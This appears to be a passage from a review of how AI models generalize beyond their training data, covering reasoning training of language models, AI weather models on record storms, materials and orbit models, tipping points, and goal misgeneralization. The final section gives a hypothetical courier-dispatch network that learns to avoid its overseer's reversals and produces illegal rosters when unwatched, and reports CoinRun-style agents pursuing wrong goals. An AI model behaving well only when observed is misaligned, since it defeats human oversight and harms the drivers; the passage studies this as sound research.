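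Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve this task reliably for long chains without writing out steps. But several ways of writing out the steps earn a high reward. A network that mostly steps backwards, but almost never leaves the right chain, will eventually wander to the right end and earn the same reward as one that follows the chain directly.

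Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training still leads to the direct method if enough of the training problems are simple, meaning that they start within a fixed number of steps of the end. Let c be the share of simple problems and n the length of each chain. After a training time of order

n² / (c × ε²),

the network steps forward with probability at least 1 − ε at every point, even from starting points that never occurred in training. Because this guarantee is for a single step, longer problems need a smaller ε. With ε = 1%, the chance of 50 forward steps in a row is at least about 60%. With ε = 0.1% it is at least 95%, but the bound on training time is a hundred times longer.

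In an experiment with chains of 12 points, every training problem started at most four steps from the end. The trained network solved all the test problems, which needed up to 11 steps, and always took the direct route. A network trained on all distances got 99.3% of answers right and solved 94.2% of problems by the direct route.

The chains had 12 points in both training and testing, so the test problems needed more steps but not longer inputs. Each step also repeats the same look-up, in which the network finds the link that starts at the last point written and writes down where it leads. The network can learn this look-up completely from short problems. Writing each point down lets it reuse the look-up, which the transformers that failed to chain two facts could not do.

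### Why long problems alone teach nothing

The names of the points carry no information, so the proof can describe the network's behaviour by its probabilities of stepping forward, stepping back and jumping elsewhere. A long jump is a step that changes the distance to the end by two or more. After a long jump, the network is equally likely to finish at either end. Its chance of a reward is therefore

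(1 − h) × r + h/2,

where h is the probability of at least one long jump and r is the chance of finishing at the right end without one.

Suppose a network makes a long jump on 20% of its steps and otherwise always moves forward, so that r = 1. Training could improve it slightly by reducing long jumps to 19% of steps.

| Steps to the end | Chance of reward at 20% | Chance of reward at 19% |
|---|---|---|
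| 2 | 82.0% | 82.8% |
| 50 | 50.0007% | 50.0013% |

The same improvement raises the reward over a thousand times more on the short problem than on the long one. On the long problem, the network still earns a reward half the time, but the reward hardly depends on what the network does, so it provides almost no training signal. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that if every training problem starts more than some fixed fraction of the chain's length from the end, the network's behaviour barely changes for a training time that grows exponentially with that length.

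Both proofs concern a one-layer network with simplified attention. The network starts with a slight preference for stepping forward, which represents the effect of pretraining. The positive result also assumes that training includes no problems of intermediate difficulty. The experiments worked without most of these restrictions.

### The same condition in pretrained models

The researchers then trained two small public language models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to solve systems of equations. Each problem had 15 unknowns with values of 0 or 1, and the equations came in scrambled order. The researchers measured difficulty by the length of the longest chain of equations leading to the unknown the model had to find. All test problems had chains of 14 links. A guess is right about half the time.

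| Links in training problems | Qwen, accuracy at 14 links | Llama, accuracy at 14 links |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Models trained only on the kind of problem in the test did little or no better than guessing, but models whose training data had no chain longer than nine links solved most of the test problems.

Mixing difficulties adds variety as well as easier problems, so a further experiment separated the two effects by keeping the number of difficulty levels the same. On a scale up to 15, one training set had problems of levels 5, 10 and 15, and the other had levels 13, 14 and 15, with the same share of the hardest problems in each. Qwen scored 96.8% on the hardest problems after training on the first set and 52.9% after training on the second. The number of difficulty levels is therefore a poor measure of coverage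 here.

Ran-Milo and colleagues note, however, that models trained only on very simple problems also failed on the hardest ones, and they leave open the minimum difficulty the training mixture needs. The four-step result for chains therefore does not show that language models can learn from easy problems alone.

### What the model must be able to do beforehand

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled the pretraining. They trained a model with 100 million weights on arithmetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 operations, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on problems from different ranges. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 128 attempts had the right answer and the right steps. This measure is lenient because a model with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt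 has a 72% chance of solving the problem (1 − 0.99^128).

On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning made the first attempt more likely to succeed but did not increase the share of problems solved within 128 attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model could still occasionally solve, increased that share for those problems and for harder ones with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42%.

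Zhang and colleagues therefore advise developers to leave out problems that the model already solves easily. This is compatible with the need for simple problems, because what counts as simple depends on the model. Ran-Milo and colleagues repeated their test with the same pretrained model, and their simplest problems had 10 operations, the most that pretraining had covered. After training on problems with 10 to 20 operations, the model solved 84.8% of the 20-operation problems at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 43.2% after training on 20-operation problems alone. In both studies, the useful additions were problems that the model could sometimes solve, so training had both successful and failed attempts to compare.

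Zhang and colleagues also varied the setting of the word problems, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. Pretraining covered one setting at every difficulty up to 20 operations, but any problems from a second setting had only two operations. When these two-operation problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed in the second setting. With 1%, it succeeded there even on problems with 20 operations. Because the reinforcement learning data covered both settings at all difficulties, this experiment shows what a model needs to start learning but doesn't show how far it can extrapolate afterwards.

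*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning worked on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining. That is far below the amount usually considered efficient for a model of that size.

### Written reasoning on new combinations

Following a longer chain repeats one familiar step, whereas Zhao, Tan and colleagues tested combinations of different steps in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025). They mainly used two operations on short strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. The researchers trained models from scratch to apply two operations in a row and write the intermediate string.

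On familiar combinations, the models got every step and answer right. In one test, training had included every pair of operations except moving the first letter twice. On problems that required this pair, the models wrote the correct intermediate steps every time but almost always gave the wrong answer, so they got only 0.01% entirely right. In another test, training had included the two operations in only one order. On problems that used the reverse order, the models gave the right answer every time but wrote the wrong steps. The order does not affect the result, since APPLE becomes CCYRN either way. On unfamiliar combinations, correct steps therefore did not indicate a correct answer, or vice versa.

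Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often producing four-letter outputs by adding or dropping letters. The results were similar for models of different sizes, and for two pretrained models with 8 and 14 billion weights that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on the task. They conclude that written reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

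That conclusion is too broad. Two operations allow only four pairs, so even the most varied training set covered just three. Networks in earlier experiments on new combinations needed much more variety, and transformers trained on a single input length had failed at counting in the same way. The models quickly learned the missing combination when examples of it were added as about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. Written reasoning can also extend to more steps than training contained, as it did in the networks of Ran-Milo and colleagues.

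Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem that, like the earlier bounds, adds a distance between the training and test distributions to the error on familiar data. For problems outside the support of the training distribution, their bound is at least twice the largest possible loss, so it is consistent with every outcome, including perfect success, and cannot explain why the models failed.

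*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of generalization on more realistic mathematics. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, using 1,000 training problems for each test.

| Kind | Example of the change from training to testing | Effect of training on the new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: the same method on a harder case | counting rectangles in an octagon, then in a 12-sided polygon | +53 points on logic puzzles, +8 in geometry |
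| Compositional: two learned skills together | common factors of integers and roots of polynomials, then common factors of polynomials | little or no gain for most pairs |
| Transformative: a new method | solving an equation by testing candidate roots, then one that needs a clever substitution | accuracy stayed near zero in most cases |

In the exploratory tests, models trained on the two easiest levels and were tested on the third. The gains did not extend to every harder level. On greatest common factor problems, accuracy at level 5 was 3% both before and after training on levels 1 to 4. In one transformative test, on matrix rank, the original model was right 70% of the time, and training lowered its accuracy by 30 percentage points. Training had strengthened a familiar method that did not suit the new problems.

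Nobody outside Qwen's developers knows which of the "new" methods its pretraining data contained, so "new" here means only new relative to the reinforcement learning stage. The experiments also used a small model and few problems, so they do not establish a limit on what larger models can do.

Sun and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1 and other leading models of early 2025, whose accuracy fell towards zero as problems became more complex. For the matrix problems that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, the share of its written reasoning spent on calculation fell from about 65% at the easiest level to under 40% at the hardest, although its calculations were more accurate at the harder levels. The model increasingly guessed answers it could have worked out, so accumulated arithmetic mistakes do not fully explain its failures.

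### What the 2026 mathematics results show

Testing a model on an open problem removes some of the uncertainty about training data, because the model can't have memorized a solution that nobody had found. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) mentions two famous examples with computer-checked proofs: AI-assisted work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and the generalized Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers. These results show that AI systems can reach answers that weren't in their training data, but not how much the methods differed from those in the data.

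A larger set of results gives a rough success rate for such attempts. Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, reports that OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that month, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. By these figures, it solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

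This matters a great deal in mathematics, because one correct proof settles a question however many attempts failed. If the proofs are written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, the user can also tell which attempts succeeded. The Xena Project (November 2026) reports in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

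The 9% is evidence that the model can solve some research problems, but it shows little about how reliable the model is. It doesn't show how often the model offered a wrong proof for one of the other 3,600 or so problems, or whether it would solve the same 372 again. Nor does it estimate the error rate in everyday use, since research problems are much harder than most requests. A user who can't check an answer needs to know how likely that particular answer is to be right.

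### Right once and right every time

Kelly and colleagues measured consistency on questions that people find easy. Their exam has 544 prompts in groups of four close variants. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated runs and close variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

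Small error rates matter when a task has many steps. If a model gets each step right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 20 steps without a mistake only 54% of the time. A second attempt helps only if someone can tell which attempt is right.

Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The results show that models that solve very hard problems can still fail easy ones. But the researchers chose questions partly because a failure would be surprising, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. A failure also doesn't show that the question lay outside the training distribution.

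### Predicting errors from inside the model

When no checker exists, the usual way to estimate whether an answer is likely to be wrong is to look at the probability the model assigned to it. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the model's internal workings provide a better signal.

One of their five tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier research had found where a model represents the intermediate results, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. The researchers then changed something irrelevant, such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign, which made the model less accurate. To predict whether an answer to such a prompt was right, they

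1. recorded the intermediate result inside the model,
2. copied it into the model's processing of several familiar prompts, and
3. checked whether the model now gave the same answer as it had to the unfamiliar prompt.

If it did, the answer had probably come from the method that works on familiar prompts, so they predicted that it was right.

They scored each prediction method by how often it ranked a right answer above a wrong one. On familiar prompts, methods based on internal mechanisms did about as well as output probabilities, or slightly better. On unfamiliar prompts, the copying method improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. The comparison used the model's output probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the method also beats confidence that a model states in words.

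The copying method also needs a description of how the model solves the task, and examples with known answers. Researchers have such descriptions for simple tasks like comparing prices, but only partial ones for broader tests of knowledge. A mathematician could not yet use the method to detect a mistake in a long new proof.

Suresh and colleagues looked for a signal that doesn't require knowing the method. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large list. In a small model trained on children's stories without typos, putting a typo in every word activated almost 30% more features. Typos also increased the number of active features in Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model. Typos in 5% of the words lowered Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 66.7% to 51.0%.

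The number of active features indicates whether an input is unusual, but it doesn't show whether the answer is wrong. At the same rate of typos, the reasoning model GPT-5-thinking-nano's accuracy on MMLU fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, so if every question with typos had triggered an alarm, most of the alarms would have been false.

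## Weather and physics models on events outside the record

Testing weather models avoids two problems that come with testing language models. Researchers know exactly what the training data contained, and the physics behind the data doesn't change. A hurricane stronger than any on record obeys the same physics as a weak one, so a change in the physics can't explain a bad forecast. Likewise, a new material or a planet on an unfamiliar orbit obeys the same physics as known ones.

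### Storms deleted from the record

AI weather models take temperature, wind, pressure and other conditions across the globe and predict what they will be a few hours later. Feeding each prediction back into the model extends the forecast to several days. Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deleted storms from this record to test whether such a model can infer the strongest tropical cyclones from weaker ones (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*).

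The researchers measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which falls as the storm intensifies. In ERA5, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) corresponds roughly to Category 3 or above. They counted a storm as Category 5, the top category, if its pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They trained FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, on five versions of the 1979–2015 record.

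| Training record | What it lacks | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | nothing | fairly good, slightly too weak |
| Random | a random quarter, but no strong storms | about the same |
| No strong storms | every moment with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, also a quarter | barely below 980 hPa |
| No strong Pacific storms | the same, for the western Pacific only | in that basin, many well below 970 hPa |
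| No strong Atlantic storms | the same, for the North Atlantic only | in that basin, many well below 970 hPa |

The researchers trained five networks on each version, with different starting weights. The test storms were the 20 that reached Category 5 in 2018–2023. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, giving 5,100 forecasts for each of the first three versions.

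In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained on a record that included strong storms had Lee's pressure falling below 970 hPa, although about a day late. Every forecast from networks trained without strong storms had Lee weakening at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for all five days. These networks also predicted weakening when forecasts started a day after a storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa. A few of their forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

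A forecast of a Category 3 storm looks plausible, so forecasters can't tell from it that a Category 5 storm is coming. Ordinary test scores didn't reveal the problem either, because the networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weak cyclones and even the paths of the strongest cyclones. The smaller training set can't explain their failure, because the random version was just as small.

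### Another ocean helps, another kind of storm doesn't

The record without strong tropical storms still contained plenty of pressures below 988 hPa, but these didn't help the networks because they came from a different kind of storm, outside the tropics. Tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat that condensing water releases, while storms at higher latitudes get theirs from contrasts between warm and cold air. In the tropics, very low pressure comes with very strong wind, but at higher latitudes it often comes with little wind.

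Training on strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. Networks that had seen none in the western Pacific predicted that every test storm there would intensify, and on 3 of the 13 they did about as well as networks trained on the full record. Sun and colleagues found this surprising, because a network can tell from its inputs where on the globe a storm is and could have learned separate rules for each ocean. FourCastNet could apply what it had learned about strong storms in one ocean to another, but it couldn't predict storms stronger than those in its training data. In this case, coverage depends on whether the training data include physically similar events, and the range of a single variable is a poor guide to it.

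Researchers often propose building physical laws into such models. Near the centre of a cyclone, for example, wind and pressure should balance in a known way. FourCastNet's forecasts violated this balance within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not its training data included strong storms. The violation therefore doesn't explain why only the networks trained without strong storms failed, and enforcing the balance might not fix the failure.

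The experiment tested one model on one kind of extreme. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because these models learn in much the same way, but they say some extremes may be easier to infer from weaker examples.

Rain may be an exception. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a network that generates rainstorms. Its developers removed the 96 most extreme storm windows from training, including Hurricane Harvey, then had it generate 32 versions of each from only the storm's initial rainfall and an instruction to produce an extreme storm. Many of the generated storms were more extreme than any left in the training data. This is a real counterexample, but on an easier task, because StormGen had to produce storms that could happen, while FourCastNet had to predict that a particular storm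 was about to intensify. The removed storms were also extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, so for some of them only the combination may have been new.

### Record-breaking heat

Removing storms from the training data means training every network from scratch. Testing existing models on real record-breaking weather takes less computation. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected heat, cold and wind records, which according to Physics World came from 2018 and 2020. The physics-based forecasts were more accurate on these events. Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* reports that the AI models predicted temperatures that were too low during heat records and too high during cold records, and that they did worse when records were broken by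 larger margins.

By October 2026 there was strong evidence in favour of AI models. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested newer AI models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. These models clearly beat the corresponding forecasts of the European weather centre ECMWF on extreme heat over land, including record-breaking heat, in every region and at every forecast length considered. Wessel and colleagues argue that many of the earlier failures came from comparing single forecasts designed to estimate different quantities.

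Suppose that today's weather leaves a 25% chance of 44 °C next week and a 75% chance of 40 °C, and the local record is 43 °C. A network trained to minimize its squared error should predict the average, 41 °C, so it will never forecast a record under these conditions, however accurately it has learned the probabilities. A single run of a physics-based model produces one possible outcome, so it will forecast a record a quarter of the time. A set of many forecasts can give the useful answer, a 25% chance of a record.

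I would expect averaging to explain many missed records, but it can't easily explain all of the earlier result.

On days that reach 44 °C, the average misses by 3 °C, while a single run has a root-mean-square error of about 3.5 °C, so averaging alone should give the AI models the smaller error. Averaging also matters most for forecasts made many days ahead, when the outcome is least certain, yet Carbon Brief reports that the gap was widest for short forecasts. The older AI models probably had trouble with records, and the newer ones have largely overcome it for heat. *Beyond the record* (2026), another study of probabilistic forecasts, also disputes that AI generally fails beyond historical extremes.

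An event that breaks a local record may also resemble events elsewhere in a global model's training data. The rain that flooded Dubai in 2024 was about twice the largest amount in the region's training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026), a review, describes a study in which two AI models forecast the rain up to eight days ahead. The study attributes this to similar events in other regions' training data, much as training on storms in one ocean helped models forecast storms in another. Success on local records therefore doesn't show that a model could forecast an event with no precedent anywhere.

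### Why good hurricane seasons don't settle it

AI models have also done well on recent tropical cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three probabilistic models on 178 of them. The two models in operational use improved on ECMWF's forecasts by a larger proportion near cyclones than globally.

Most cyclones resemble earlier ones, so a model's average error is a weak test of extrapolation. If 4 of 178 storms were stronger than anything in training and a model's errors on them were twice the usual size, its average error would rise by only about 2%. Even a season with several Category 5 storms tests little extrapolation, because the training record already contains many. Scores for a storm's path are an even weaker test, since large-scale winds largely determine the path and those winds are not rare. The networks trained without strong storms predicted paths well too. Zhang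 and colleagues note that AI models have tended to beat physics-based ones on paths but make larger errors on intensity, and that the results depend on the event. AI models forecast the North American winter storm of 2021 well, but did worse than the physics-based model on that year's heatwave in the Pacific Northwest.

### New materials that were not really new

In materials science, out-of-distribution tests are often easier than they look. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, ran more than 700 tests that their field would normally call out-of-distribution. For each test, they trained models without a whole group of materials, such as everything containing magnesium or every crystal with a certain symmetry, and then tested the models on that group. The models mainly predicted formation energy, the energy change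 when elements combine into a material.

Most of the tests were easy. When the researchers left out one element at a time, the best model, a graph network, had an R² above 0.95 in 85% of the tests. A much simpler method based on decision trees exceeded that score in 68%. The worst results were for hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

To see why, Li and colleagues took a model's internal features for each material, reduced them to two dimensions, and estimated how densely the training materials filled the area around each test material.

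| Left out of training | Share of test materials in well-covered areas | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Materials with five or more elements | 92% | smaller error than on familiar materials |
| Magnesium | 76% | much lower R² for the other 24% |
| Oxygen | 13% | R² above 0.9 in covered areas, near 0 elsewhere |
| Hydrogen | 13% | R² of 0.8 in covered areas, poor elsewhere |

Li and colleagues conclude that success on materials with five or more elements is mostly interpolation. Other researchers had presented it as an ability that emerges in large models.

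More training data kept reducing errors on materials in well-covered areas, but it increased them on fluorine and hydrogen compounds. Growing the training set from 100 to 100,000 materials made already bad predictions for fluorine compounds worse. For hydrogen compounds, going from 10,000 to a million made the error five times as large. The smaller training set had produced errors centred on zero, but with more data the model increasingly overestimated the energy, because it was learning the chemistry of the other elements in more detail and hydrogen doesn't follow that chemistry.

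The input format also mattered. A language model that reads each element's name as a separate symbol did worst in most of the tests that left out an element, despite good in-distribution accuracy. The other models receive properties such as an element's row in the periodic table or its electron density, so an unseen element can still resemble familiar ones. Models given such properties and trained on only about 1,200 structures made from six neighbouring metals reached an R² of 0.87 to 0.93 on the metal left out, compared with 0.93 in-distribution.

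This coverage check doesn't require correct answers, so a developer can run it before measuring any new material. It is only a rough guide because predictions for some materials in dense areas still had large errors, and the map comes from the same model whose reliability is in question. *From Autonomous Knowledge Generation to Generalizable Property Prediction* (2026) also suggests that diversity helps. As its database of optical materials grew, success on unseen materials followed the number of distinct materials rather than the number of records, although other things changed at the same time.

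### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which let him predict where a planet would be. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits by gravity, using laws that also apply to problems unrelated to orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer learns something like Kepler's description or Newton's explanation. They trained one with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions in new ones with an R² above 0.9999.

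The researchers then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. If the network already represented the quantities in Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. For our own solar system, they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they ran a program that searches for a formula to match the network's predictions. Newton's law says that

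force ∝ m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. As a control, the researchers gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities. The program recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples.

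One objection to the test is that the network can't work out the force from a planet's path, because the force depends on the planet's mass, which hardly affects the path. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this objection. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces so that mass made no difference, and in the larger test they supplied two true forces from every test orbit. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its predictions led to another wrong formula.

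The control still had an advantage, because it received the masses directly. The five formulas are weaker evidence than the poor force predictions, because a formula search will fit any errors in the predictions. It can therefore return five odd formulas even if the network does not apply five odd laws.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so at the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring positions were as unrelated as those for distant ones. Even after training, the best linear readout of a position from its symbol had an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, the network can't compute the distances it needs to calculate forces.

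Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise to the inputs during training, which stopped small errors from building up. The network then predicted orbits well, but its method was still closer to Kepler's ellipses than to Newton's forces. Its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9).

This changed when they let the network see only the last two positions. For short time steps, Newton's laws give

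next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The first two terms are simple arithmetic, so the network only has to work out the acceleration, which is the force per unit of mass. The force could be read from the network with an R² of about 0.999 when it was given two positions. A network given 100 positions could instead fit an ellipse and continue it, a method that copes better with noise and predicted orbits more accurately. Choosing the network with the best predictions would therefore have selected the one that represented the force less well.

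The reply doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues showed that the force can be read from the network, but they did not test whether the network uses it when adapted to a new task. They only speculate that a network with Newton's method would do better far outside its training data. They also had to know that two positions are enough, which is part of the law the network was supposed to discover.

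### How far past a tipping point

Many systems behave very differently once some condition, called a control parameter, passes a critical value, called a tipping point. For example, a steady chemical reaction starts to oscillate, or a regular flow becomes chaotic. If a model's training data comes from only one side of a tipping point, it contains no examples of the behaviour on the other side.

Low error on the familiar side is not enough. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) concludes that neither a network's architecture nor a low short-term prediction error guarantees extrapolation to a new regime. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, looked for the structure that would help. They studied models that learn a whole family of systems at once. All systems in the family share most of the model, and one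 number, l, adjusts the weights for each system:

weights = shared part + l × adjustable part.

After training, l usually tracks the control parameter, so one can predict an unseen system by extrapolating l. Trede and colleagues found three reasons why this fails.

The first problem is that the model lets its control parameter, l, affect every part of the system, whereas a real control parameter usually affects only one or two. The training data don't determine the unnecessary links, and their effect grows as l moves away from the training values. The remedy is to penalize these links during training. The researchers tested this on the Lorenz equations, a simple model of heated air, training only on parameter values up to 22.5, where the system always settles down. It becomes chaotic at about 24 to 25. Models with and without the penalty did about equally well on the training values, but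 the ordinary models failed at the transition to chaos, while the penalized ones reproduced the chaotic behaviour well past it.

The second reason is that a single number has to control both where a system comes to rest and how quickly it returns there after a disturbance. In the Lorenz equations, the resting points move with the square root of the parameter's distance from a critical value, while the local behaviour changes in direct proportion to the parameter. No single number can match both, so the researchers used a separate number for each. They tested this on a model of how cells break down sugar, training only on values where the reaction is steady. The split models correctly predicted that the reaction would start to oscillate at lower values and become steady again at still lower ones. Adding a second number to an ordinary model, without giving the two numbers separate roles, did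 not have the same effect.

The third problem has no remedy, but it does have a calculable limit. It affects models that jump from one time step to the next. Take a single quantity that grows at a rate proportional to the control parameter, and let s be the rate times the length of the step. In one step the quantity is multiplied by

eˢ = 1 + s + s²/2 + …,

but a model whose weights depend on l in a straight line can only produce 1 + s. The error is roughly s²/2. If the tolerance is 0.005 per step, s must stay below 0.1. With a time step of 0.1 and a growth rate equal to the control parameter, the model's reliable range ends when the parameter reaches 1. With a time step of 0.05, it ends at 2.

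For several quantities, the condition becomes

½ × ‖(J₀ − I + l × J₁)²‖ ≤ ε.

Here J₀ + l × J₁ is the model's table of how a small change in each quantity affects every quantity one step later. The table I describes a system in which nothing changes, the double bars denote a table's size, and ε is the tolerance. Everything except the tolerance comes from the trained model, so a user can calculate the limit before seeing any data from the new regime.

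The model cannot be trusted beyond the limit, but its predictions before that point are not guaranteed to be good. The limit covers only the largest part of one kind of error and assumes that the model has otherwise learned the local behaviour correctly. It also gives the error for a single step, which does not translate directly into an error in the location of a tipping point. The limit does not apply to continuous-time models, because they avoid this problem.

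The successes also depend on assumptions about the system. The control parameter must enter the equations in a simple form, ideally by multiplying some of their terms, and must affect only a few of the links between quantities. To reach new values of the parameter, the researchers also had to extend its relationship with l beyond the training range. They chose among three simple types of curve by cross-validation inside that range, but the sine experiments showed that this method can pick the wrong one. Many textbook systems meet these assumptions, but Trede and colleagues acknowledge that others may not.

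*Extrapolating learned dynamics across bifurcations based on generalized synchronization* (2026) also extrapolates across tipping points, using a different type of network. It proves error bounds that hold under certain conditions, and the network's predictions become less accurate further from the training data. Past a tipping point into chaos, even a very good model can predict only the kind of behaviour and its long-run statistics, because tiny differences in the starting state keep growing and eventually make any forecast of the exact path wrong.

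## Trained goals and dispositions in new situations

Suppose the courier company trains a network to assign drivers while a dispatcher watches. The dispatcher reverses any roster that breaks the legal limits on working hours, and each reversal reduces the network's reward. The network would earn full reward whether its goal was to keep drivers within the limits or to avoid rosters that the dispatcher will reverse. The two goals favor the same rosters in every training example. At night, when nobody is watching, only the first goal rules out illegal rosters, so a network that had learned the second could produce them very efficiently.

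A neural network can keep its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. Most of the failures described so far were failures of skill, such as a weather model that couldn't forecast strong cyclones. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They say a system has a goal if assuming that goal helps an observer predict its behaviour, whether or not the network represents the goal internally. They point out that an incompetent system can mostly cause accidents, while a competent one with the wrong goal becomes more dangerous as its abilities improve.

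### The coin at the end of the level

Koch and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, so it had to learn to play rather than memorize a route. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, often straight past the coin.

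An agent that crosses the level picks up many coins by accident, so its success rate can be misleading. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels with moved coins. A program that only moved or jumped to the right, without any input from the screen, got it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage could easily come from avoiding monsters. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

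Even "reach the end of the level" doesn't quite describe what the agent had learned. One part of its network chooses actions, and another estimates future reward. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin didn't noticeably change it. When Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. Going to the coin, going to the wall and moving right all fit the training levels. The part that estimates reward had learned to value reaching the wall, while the part that chooses actions had learned to keep moving right.

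The researchers then trained further agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Goal failures, in which the agent missed the coin and reached the end, became rarer as the share rose. In the comments on jbkjr and Langosco's *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), a post about the same experiments, a reader noted from the graph that 2% was enough to cut goal failures to a third. The reader also noticed that agents now died or got stuck more often, and guessed that they had learned from a few moved coins that running right was not enough, but had not learned what to do instead. An agent that dies early can't run past the coin to the end, so some of the drop in goal failures may not mean that agents had learned a better goal.

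### Other goals that came apart

Koch and colleagues found the same kind of failure in three maze games. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) added cases from other settings, including a language model given only examples in its prompt. The first three rows below come from Koch and colleagues and the last two from Shah and colleagues.

| Training or examples | What changed | What the system did |
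|---|---|---|
| Cheese always in the upper right corner of a maze | cheese anywhere | went to the corner |
| Reward for reaching a yellow gem | a yellow star and a red gem | almost always went to the star |
| Reward for opening chests, with twice as many chests as keys | twice as many keys as chests | collected every key before opening the last chests |
| Reward for visiting spheres in the right order, with an expert to follow | a partner that visits them in a wrong order | followed the partner and collected penalties |
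| Ten sums, each with two unknowns to ask the user about | a sum with no unknowns | asked "What's 6?" before answering |

In the fourth case, the agent could observe its own past rewards, so it had the information to notice that following the partner was a mistake.

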